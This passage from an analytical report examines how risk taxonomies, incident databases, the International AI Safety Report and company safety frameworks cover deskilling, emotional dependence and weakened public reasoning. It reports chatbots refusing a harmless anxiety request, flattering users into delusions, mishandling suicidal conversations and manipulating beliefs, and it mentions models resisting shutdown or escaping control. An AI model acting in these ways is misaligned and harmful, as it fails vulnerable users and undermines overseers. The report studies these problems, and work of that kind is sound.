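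The experts also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance and unsafe use, with a median of 4 out of 5. The paper attributes this to the harm to people when medical AI fails. That explanation covers the doctor in harm A only if the software fails or is unavailable. One expert pointed out that organisations that deploy AI have incentives to ignore even effective measures against overreliance. For example, a hospital might skip regular sessions without the software because they take time.

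### AI welfare

The survey had a more obvious gap on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could be harmed. The repository includes this as a subdomain, so the researchers asked the 48 participants who claimed expertise in it to rate its severity. But every column in the rubric concerns harm to people, their institutions and property, or the environment. The researchers instructed participants to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

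Many experts found the risk about AI welfare difficult to rate. Some rated the harm that AI systems might suffer, while others rated the harm to people if society wrongly came to believe that AI systems can suffer. One expert put the chance that the risk was "nothing" at over 99.999%, but thought that in the remaining cases the suffering might be far worse than all factory farming. Experts could not properly express that view on the survey's scale, whose highest level starts at a million human deaths.

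Saeri and colleagues put the AI welfare ratings in the supplement instead of the main figures, and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the subject is unimportant. This was the right decision, but they still count AI welfare in their claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

Overreliance got no such treatment, and its score appears in the ranking with the others. The only warning specific to it is the remark about what the rubric may not capture. The difference is partly justified, because overreliance harms people and experts could record at least the deaths and financial costs it causes. But the two problems are similar enough that the ranking should have included a clearer warning about cognitive and psychological harm.

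People outside the survey also disagree about whether AI welfare belongs on a list of risks. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025, citing the lack of scientific consensus on whether AI systems could be conscious. In an essay the same year, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that such research is premature and dangerous because it encourages people to believe that machines are conscious when there is no evidence that they are. Suleyman also describes a risk, but to people who become attached to a chatbot or campaign for its rights. This risk is close to harm B, and the rubric has no column for it either.

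## Taxonomies built from users' accounts and reported incidents

The experts in the 2026 survey rated risks that other researchers had listed, using a rubric with no column for psychological harm. Other teams have built taxonomies from news reports of harm or the accounts of people who say AI harmed them. These taxonomies cover emotional dependence and reinforced delusion in much more detail than most. They still mostly miss loss of skill, because people often don't notice it and journalists rarely write about it.

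### What chatbot users described

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people in the United States, nearly all through a website that pays users for feedback. All had experience of mental health problems and said a chatbot had affected them badly. They described what the chatbot did, how it affected them and what was happening in their lives at the time.

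The team kept 290 accounts. Two researchers read about a quarter of these and drafted categories, which four researchers then refined. Once the whole team had agreed on a list, seven advocates for people with mental health problems reviewed it in workshops. The taxonomy has three parts:

| Part | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI behaviour | 19 | Excessive agreement or flattery; emotional insensitivity; refusing to help |
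| Psychological impact | 21 | Emotional attachment; reinforced false beliefs; social withdrawal; over-reliance |
| User's context | 15 | Past trauma; current state of mind; use of the chatbot for companionship |

One participant told a chatbot about noises at home, and it suggested that the participant's past schizophrenia might be the cause. The participant began to distrust their own senses, although a doctor had diagnosed only a mild condition. Another became attached to a chatbot because talking to it felt like "the only way I was being heard".

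A third participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot refused without properly explaining why, which made the participant's anxiety worse. A tester who checks only whether a model produces harmful text would count that refusal as a success. The researchers classified it as a harmful behaviour because they started from the user's experience.

Separating behaviour, impact and context also avoids a problem with the MIT repository, which gives each risk a single category. Chandra and colleagues found that the same behaviour can affect two people differently, and that quite different behaviours can have the same effect. But 19 behaviours, 21 impacts and 15 contexts allow 5,985 combinations, far more than anyone could realistically test.

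Harm B, dependence on a chatbot or a delusion that it confirms, fits this taxonomy better than it fits any earlier one. Lost skill fits less well. One participant worried about thinking less critically after relying on AI for ideas, and the researchers counted this as over-reliance. But people can report a decline only if they notice it, and a doctor who has become worse at finding tumours doesn't know about the ones they missed.

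About half the accounts described an effect that interfered with daily life, and in 7.6% the effect lasted up to a year or more. These figures don't measure how often chatbots harm people, because the researchers excluded anyone who hadn't had a bad experience. The survey also can't establish that the chatbot was responsible. Someone who turns to a chatbot while depressed may get worse for other reasons and sincerely blame the chatbot. The accounts are therefore good evidence of which kinds of harm a taxonomy should include, but not of how common or severe those harms are.

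### A taxonomy for the general public

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is intended for journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens. More than 25 volunteers worked from over 1,500 cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. Members labelled the same incidents separately, then rewrote the definitions they had interpreted differently. The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

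Psychological harm is one of the nine types and covers 11 specific harms, including addiction, isolation, self-harm and radicalisation. It also includes over-reliance, which the group defines as an "unfettered and/or obsessive belief" in a system's accuracy or another of its qualities. According to the definition, this can lead to complacency and a lack of critical thinking. An incident can have several labels, so one record can include a user's delusion, isolation and self-harm.

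The doctor in harm A is still hard to place. None of the psychological labels covers loss of skill, and a doctor can get out of practice without holding obsessive beliefs about the software. The labels also overlap, since addiction is both a specific harm and a possible result of over-reliance. At the time of publication, nobody outside the working group had tested whether the taxonomy was easy to use.

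Abercrombie and colleagues also compared their list with eight others. They mark only one of these, the CSET framework, as lacking psychological harm, and that framework is one of the two sources of the expert survey's rubric. The other source is a severity scale with the same ten kinds of harm, and it is also based on CSET's work, according to Mylius (2025) in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The survey team therefore probably inherited its omission of psychological harm from both sources.

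### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is one of the best-known public records of harm from AI. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. A language model then sorts the incidents into the seven domains of the MIT repository. The database's website gives totals for the five largest domains, from a set of 988 incidents. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give all seven totals for a larger version from June 2026:

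| Domain | Of 988 incidents | Of 1,498 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 243 |
| Misinformation | 109 | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | not given | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | not given | 24 |

Human-computer interaction, the domain that covers overreliance and lost autonomy, accounts for 2.8% of incidents. In the smaller set, this domain and socioeconomic harm together had only 40 incidents. The pattern is similar in *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news reports, where neither overreliance nor loss of agency is among the six most common subdomains.

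The figure of 42 is probably too low even as a count of what newspapers reported, because each incident is assigned only one domain and some cases of harm B are probably counted elsewhere. The count also depends on the taxonomy. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, who sorted incidents from the same database using a scheme from Google DeepMind. They found that most incidents arose from people's interaction with AI, and that harm to "human autonomy and integrity" was among the most common kinds. That heading presumably covers much that MIT's scheme classifies as misuse or discrimination.

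Even the incidents classified under overreliance may have little to do with lost skill. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses MIT's subdomains to classify 9,001 incidents from three databases. Its discussion of overreliance and unsafe use covers Tesla's driver-assistance systems as well as chatbots. A driver who trusts a car too much and crashes has over-relied on AI, but the crash is a sudden accident, unlike a gradual loss of ability.

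The databases are also incomplete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a small comparison of incidents with "agent" in their titles. The AIAAIC Repository had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both.

### What developers and researchers wrote down

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares reported incidents with the risks that developers and researchers expected. Its main source is Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and describe them in documents called model cards. The team collected 461,181 cards from July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and in about 53,000 of those the developer had left the standard template blank. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,863 risks.

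The team then compared everything the developers had written, including repeated warnings, with the MIT repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44%) and about technical failures and other safety problems (37%). These two domains also made up about half of the incidents. The other five differed more:

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
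|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The study concludes that both groups pay too little attention to malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. The criticism is fair for developers, but the researchers' 17% for malicious use is not far below that category's share of incidents.

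Developers wrote almost nothing about dependence or lost autonomy, which is understandable because someone who uploads a model for others to build on may never meet its users. Some model cards warn people not to rely on a model for legal advice or urgent medical decisions. These warnings are useful, but they concern wrong answers and don't cover the skills a person can lose even when the model's answers are right.

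The study describes researchers' concern about human-computer interaction, shown in the last row, as forward-looking, because slow harms are harder to trace and less likely to make the news. It rejects the reading that researchers worry more than three times as much as they should. Comparing shares can also mislead, because if reports of deepfake scams double, the share for every other domain falls, even if just as many people become dependent on chatbots as before.

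### Why slow harms rarely become incidents

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record of it. That record then has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

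A fatal crash involving a self-driving car can pass all six because it happens to a particular person on a particular day, and investigators can examine the car. A doctor's skill, however, fades gradually. If AI caused the entire fall in detection among the Polish doctors, it led them to miss growths in about six more patients out of every hundred, but nobody could identify those patients. Any one of those misses might have been an ordinary mistake, and the hospital would have little reason to tell a journalist about it.

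Because a harm has to pass every filter, modest differences multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a gradual loss of skill has a 30% chance. The crash then has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of reaching the database, and the loss of skill has a 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, chance. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain 729 crashes for every case of lost skill. A harm can therefore be common and still be almost absent from the record.

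The definitions would allow some slow harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose definition includes a "series of events". But the monitor groups news articles over four-day periods, which suits a crash much better than a decline over several months.

Databases also miss most cases of harm B, although it often has an identifiable victim. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations with American users in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, six of them about individual people. Using rates that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT, they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations. The estimate is rough because it assumes other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and most of these conversations probably did not end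 in injury, but the six individual cases still clearly don't show the scale of the problem.

The trend in entries was also misleading, because having only two matching entries for 2024 could make it look as if chatbots had become much more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of conversations about suicide or self-harm that went wrong fell from about 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The number that went wrong still rose, because about three times as many people were having these conversations.

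Press attention probably explains part of the increase in entries. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving human-computer interaction, including psychosis linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the general rise in incidents is partly due to greater media scrutiny. The database also accepts alleged harms, so it can list a lawsuit over a suicide as an incident before anyone has established what part the chatbot played.

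Companies' own reports do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the reports that American-listed companies file for investors, and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents. They also checked whether the companies had warned of the same kind of risk. For the 65 incidents that involved damage to the information ecosystem, which is part of harm C, no company had done so before the incident or in its next report. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that such harm costs companies little because a harm to the whole public rarely gives any one person a legal claim. They could not see the companies' actual costs, however, so some companies may have had undisclosed losses.

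For harms too private or diffuse for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems. Hospital records can likewise reveal lost skill, as they did in the Polish study, where no single examination would have counted as an incident.

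## The International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026

Experts can include a harm in an official report even if it rarely appears in incident databases. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had no section on how AI affects people's skills, judgment or emotional lives. The second edition, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, covers all three in a section called "Risks to human autonomy", even though the total number of risks in the report fell from thirteen to eight.

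The series grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Both editions cover general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task), and neither recommends specific policies. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, so officials are probably more likely to come across the reports' risk categories than those of an academic taxonomy.

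### From thirteen risks to eight

Both editions use the same three classes of risk. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended, and systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society.

| Class | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
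| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; the global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

Labour markets are the only systemic risk on both lists. Neither the table of contents nor the executive summary of the 2025 edition mentions human autonomy, overreliance or emotional dependence. The closest passage in the summary is about people who ask for medical or legal advice, get false answers, and often don't know the product's limitations. It doesn't cover people who get correct answers for years and can no longer manage without them.

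Most of the 2025 list came from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which had already covered jobs, the research divide, market concentration, energy use, privacy and copyright. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, objects that the edition lists risks without considering how complete the lists are or how the contributors chose them. The 2026 edition only partly meets this objection, because its introduction explains why the scope became narrower but not why autonomy was added. The growth of companion apps, chatbots designed for emotional engagement, was probably one reason, since Bengio and colleagues note that some of these apps now have tens of millions of users.

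### The case for a narrower scope

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities partly to leave broader concerns to the UN panel, and partly because, they argue, a careful review is most useful where scientific understanding is thinnest. Policymakers there face what they call an evidence dilemma: if they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the Bletchley Declaration singled out risks at the frontier.

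The narrower scope left room for seven pages on autonomy, two more than on labour markets, but it also excluded some harms for which the evidence was good. In 2025 Bengio had listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were "already well established". Scientists have good reason to concentrate on open questions, but a minister who assumes that the eight remaining risks are the eight most serious will be misled.

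The 2026 edition dropped the sections on the research divide and market concentration, besides the topics that Bengio and colleagues name as dropped, such as bias and copyright. Market concentration matters for harm A, a doctor's loss of unaided skill. The 2025 edition warned that if hospitals all rely on a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt many of them at once. Doctors who can still work unaided are the obvious backup, and harm A removes it. The 2026 edition added a section on this skill but dropped the one on such faults, so neither edition has sections on both.

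Dropping privacy left a similar gap. People tell a companion chatbot things they might not tell a friend, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN body, treats this "data extraction through intimacy" as a serious risk of companions. The 2026 section on autonomy discusses companions at some length but doesn't mention this risk.

Autonomy fits the new scope awkwardly. A companion chatbot doesn't need a frontier model, and researchers had studied excessive trust in automation in aviation long before today's chatbots. The section's first example of lost skill is the Polish colonoscopy study, which involved software that only marks polyps and isn't general-purpose AI. Autonomy clearly qualifies as an "emerging" risk if the word means uncertain, but if it means dependent on the most advanced models, much of the section should have been dropped along with bias. Including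 autonomy was the right decision, but the rule about scope doesn't fully explain it.

### Authenticity, agency and competence

Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and don't result from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

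A patient's decision to have an operation is authentic if she wants it for her own reasons and nobody has tricked her into it. She has agency if she can really choose either option. If she can't understand the risks or control her fear, both authenticity and agency suffer, even if nobody has deceived or constrained her. In the same way, an honest and obedient AI system could reduce someone's autonomy just by leaving them less able to think a decision through.

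The section groups its evidence under decision-making competence, self-regulation and wellbeing, and information environments. Harm C, a population that reasons and deliberates less well, fits this scheme better than it fits most taxonomies, because weaker reasoning and worse information both count as damage to autonomy. Harm A fits less well, because a doctor who misses more tumours without the software has lost an ability but can still set goals and make decisions. The patient suffers most, possibly without any loss of autonomy.

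Harm B covers dependence on a chatbot and delusions that it confirms. Dependence counts as a failure of self-regulation. Delusions are included through mental health, which Bengio and colleagues cover because it affects whether people can hold accurate beliefs and act on their values. They call this a "more indirect" effect on autonomy. That puts psychosis and suicide in the report, but the reason is strange, because loss of autonomy is not the main harm when someone dies. Read strictly, the definition also leaves out people whom a chatbot makes miserable without affecting any of their decisions.

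### What the evidence supports

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, has some of the strongest evidence in the section. Studies of older automation found that people overlook problems the system fails to flag and act on its advice when it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data. Participants made fewer corrections when correcting took extra effort, and those who thought well of AI also made fewer.

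The result about effort is more convincing than the one about attitudes, because researchers can vary how much work a correction takes, while AI enthusiasts may differ from sceptics in other ways. Even the result about effort might partly reflect a general dislike of extra work, since people may also leave a colleague's mistakes alone when fixing them is tedious. The experiment is evidence of overreliance, not of lost skill, because people who let a wrong label stand may still be able to see that it is wrong.

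The evidence on critical thinking is weaker than the executive summary implies. The summary cites early evidence that relying on AI tools "can weaken critical thinking skills". The evidence described in the relevant section is the colonoscopy study and a survey in which 666 people assessed their own critical thinking. Neither tested whether anyone had become worse at weighing an argument. The section is more careful and calls for further studies, but many officials will read only the summary.

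Some studies link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or make no measurable difference. Bengio and colleagues add that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more, so loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it. The number of users is also a poor estimate of the number of people at risk. In a survey of 404 regular users of companions, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of the wish for company.

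There is also some evidence that chatbots designed for mental health care can produce small to moderate improvements in depression, partly because they are available at any hour. General chatbots are less predictable. When researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suicide-related questions, all three reliably refused to explain dangerous methods and answered harmless factual questions, but they differed on questions in between, such as the easiest way to buy a gun in the United States.

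Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how AI affects human autonomy. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction, so two teams that both claim to measure it may be measuring different things. They also have little access to records of how people use chatbots, so the section relies on OpenAI's own percentages for signs of emotional attachment and mental health crises. Few studies last long enough to distinguish a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. Bengio and colleagues mention a worry that people who get worse at making decisions will also get worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, but they include this among the societal effects they consider highly speculative.

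### Manipulation, errors and flattery

The 2026 edition has a category for autonomy but also covers parts of the topic elsewhere. Its definition of autonomy depends on freedom from manipulation, but manipulation has its own section under malicious use. The report treats fabricated information mainly as a reliability problem, under malfunctions. It discusses sycophancy in the autonomy section, where it covers information environments.

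Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are poisoning him and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot agrees and invents a medical study as support, which he doesn't check. The invented study is a malfunction, while the flattery and his failure to check are risks to autonomy. If the company had designed the chatbot to exploit his fear and keep him talking, the case might also count as manipulation. An official who wants to protect people like him would have to consult sections from all three classes.

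Some of the report's most direct evidence on how a chatbot's design could lead to harm B is in a different chapter, on risk management. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs, promoting conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of how tests before release can miss problems.

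Some overlap is unavoidable, and the report refers readers from one section to another. The problem with putting manipulation under malicious use is that a chatbot can influence millions of people without anyone intending it. In a study that appears in the autonomy section, people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their opinions shifted towards the views the chatbot suggested.

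The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts persuasion under human rights, information and democracy instead. It attributes the harm mainly to how companies design and deploy their systems, and cites research in which additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive. This placement changes the remedy, because a regulator would examine how a company trains its model as well as looking for propagandists. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, agrees with the panel about design but argues that its definition of AI undermines the point by leaving out the people who build and train the systems. This criticism is fair, and it matters for harm B because a chatbot's tendency to flatter depends partly on choices its developers make in training.

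A risk's class also affects the safeguards described for it. Bengio and colleagues favour "defence-in-depth", using several independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. They acknowledge that this may work less well for systemic risks, the class that includes autonomy. For overreliance, they describe other measures, such as lessons in using AI well and "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend on AI too much. They see the main obstacle as convenience, since making people do work unaided takes away part of the benefit of handing it to AI.

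### Children and the UN panel

The autonomy section mentions children only once, in a sentence on how early contact with AI may shape their skills and habits. Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* criticises the edition for leaving significant evidence gaps about how AI affects children's autonomy, and stresses that children are vulnerable as they develop. The CCAI researchers and their collaborators published a white paper on the subject for the AI summit in India in February 2026.

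The criticism also applies to the framework. Authenticity means acting on values that are one's own, but a ten-year-old is still forming values, perhaps partly in conversation with a chatbot, so it is hard to say which are the child's own. Competence again raises the problem of never-skilling, since a child may have no earlier level to decline from. A section on children would have needed a different standard, such as what children of the same age can normally do.

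The UN has dealt with children separately. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and other bodies, sets out what governments should do to protect children's rights. It is useful but doesn't replace a review of the evidence. The UN panel names child safety in the title of one of its seven domains and goes somewhat further than Bengio and colleagues, raising the concern that AI toys could draw small children into one-sided attachments and displace the human contact they need for early development.

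The panel has also taken up much of what the 2026 edition dropped, including bias, privacy and environmental damage. But it published its first report in July, five months after Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope, partly in anticipation of its work. The panel doesn't aim to be complete either, and says it concentrates on some of the most pressing issues. Coverage of lost skill is still scattered. The panel mentions AI's effects on skill, along with overreliance, in a point about how to measure a country's capacity to govern AI, far from its findings on companions. A risk that each group leaves to the other could easily be missing from both reports.

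The panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects and has named child safety as a possible topic. Its first brief, in September 2026, was about loss of control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

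## What AI companies test for

AI companies themselves decide what to test for before they release a model. They publish their rules for the most serious risks in frontier safety frameworks, which focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or speed up AI research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set no threshold in their frameworks for users losing skills or becoming emotionally dependent on AI. The nearest category is persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added it to its own five months later as "harmful manipulation". All three companies have studied how chatbots affect people's beliefs, skills or feelings, but mostly outside these frameworks.

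### How a framework works

A framework names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and specifies what the company will do if a model reaches it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one such capability is helping people make biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model, such as refusals that are hard to get around and monitoring that catches people who try.

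A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI would then stop developing the model until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough.

To assess a model's risk, OpenAI tests what the model knows about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get past the normal version's refusals. An internal group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

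This kind of test can show whether a model is able to explain how to grow a pathogen, but not whether its users will become dependent on the model.

### The current frameworks

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company added a second document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, but said that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December.

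| Company | Risks with a threshold | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; faster AI research and misalignment | "Severe", with no figure; a lower tier covers "significant" harm from some of these risks |
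| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

Companies define some of these thresholds in detail. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause. If a model's effective scale normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate, because two years' progress would happen in one. Nobody has written a comparably detailed threshold for a decline in users' skills.

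Companies don't always stop development when a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

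OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. Adding cognitive harm to a framework would therefore not guarantee that a company would hold back a harmful product.

### Persuasion and manipulation

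OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the level in the table above.
- **Net new:** people couldn't cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

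OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 and wrote that the risk did not fit these criteria, but it did not discuss them one by one. Persuasion probably fits the last one least, because a propaganda campaign takes time and people can answer it or change their minds again. It is also hard to trace thousands of deaths to persuasion by a chatbot, though someone who believes that propaganda has helped start wars might disagree.

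OpenAI also argued that many problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations. It said it would continue to study models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional wellbeing.

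Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised OpenAI's clearer risk categories, while others had concerns about the changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

As a middle option, OpenAI could have put persuasion in its "research categories", which it created for capabilities that don't yet meet the five criteria but might contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there, even though it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, whereas researchers can study persuasion with ordinary volunteers. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a nuclear attack would clearly be severe enough, while persuasion might never be. But a research category exists partly to work out how a harm might happen, and OpenAI could have used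 one to find out how severe the harm from persuasion might become.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. The threshold applies only if these changes happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and could reasonably be expected to result in additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google called the threshold exploratory and still did in April 2026.

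Google agrees with OpenAI that manipulation works slowly. It cites the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against very costly security, not as reasons to exclude the risk. That security protects a model from theft or tampering, but it doesn't protect people who talk to the model through Google's own app. A model that reached the threshold would also need safeguards on its release, such as further safety training and monitoring.

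A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for manipulation with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to no AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again and looked at what people did. They studied both how well manipulation worked and the model's tendency to attempt it. This method could show that a model changes someone's mind in a single session, but it would need a much longer follow-up to detect dependence.

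OpenAI has since added manipulation back to its documents, because it now has legal duties to assess the risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers influence operations, election interference and other forms of "strategic distortion of human behavior". OpenAI sets three tiers of risk for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

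Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion. Its policy covers manipulation of users mainly in connection with sabotage, where evidence that a model isn't inclined to manipulate people could help show that the model is safe to rely on.

### The test harms under these frameworks

Harm A, a doctor's loss of unaided skill, falls outside all three frameworks. OpenAI's "net new" criterion clearly excludes the Polish case, because the centres introduced their polyp-detection software in 2021 and it wasn't a frontier model. Google's rules treat manipulation as a form of misuse, which requires a "threat actor", and a hospital that buys useful software isn't one. Anthropic's thresholds don't cover the case because the software doesn't build weapons or sabotage anything.

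Google's threshold requires misuse, so it can leave out harm B, in which a user becomes dependent on a chatbot or the chatbot confirms a delusion. Someone who comes to believe over several weeks that the neighbours are poisoning him has changed his beliefs, but if the chatbot's replies were merely sycophantic, nobody misused it. The case might count if a company deliberately built a companion app to exploit lonely people, but Google would still have to expect harm on a severe scale.

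Harm B could conceivably reach OpenAI's level of severity. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots handled suicidal thoughts or self-harm badly in about 4 million American conversations in 2025. If one in 1,000 of those conversations led to a grave injury, there would be 4,000 injuries. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it could be far lower. But even 4,000 separate injuries wouldn't meet the newer document's numerical example of severe harm, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

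The closest match to harm C, a population that reasons and deliberates less well, is the concern in Google's framework that AI might reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The phrase could describe a public that can no longer judge arguments about AI. But Google uses it for models that speed up AI research or undermine human control, so a gradual decline in public reasoning would not trigger any of its thresholds. OpenAI's manipulation category covers harm C if someone runs a campaign to mislead voters, but not if voters reason less well because they are out of practice.

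### What companies and researchers write about

Frameworks cover only the most severe risks, so a company might deal with milder ones in its other safety work. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for this in technical reports and other documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven model families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek. They searched for keywords, then checked by hand whether companies used them in the relevant sense. They counted a topic if a company discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to reduce the risk.

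Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and weapons and cyberattacks got more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction got very little attention. This result is more convincing because even a brief discussion by a company would have met the standard.

They also counted research papers, and 10 of about 18,000 from 2025 concerned cognitive or mental health. This count is less precise because there were too many papers to check the keyword search results by hand. The search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". None of these appears in the title of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the Anthropic study in which programmers learned less with an AI assistant. The list doesn't include "sycophancy", so the search could miss papers about flattering chatbots that don't also mention something like mental health. It could also miss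 papers that spell "overreliance" without a hyphen.

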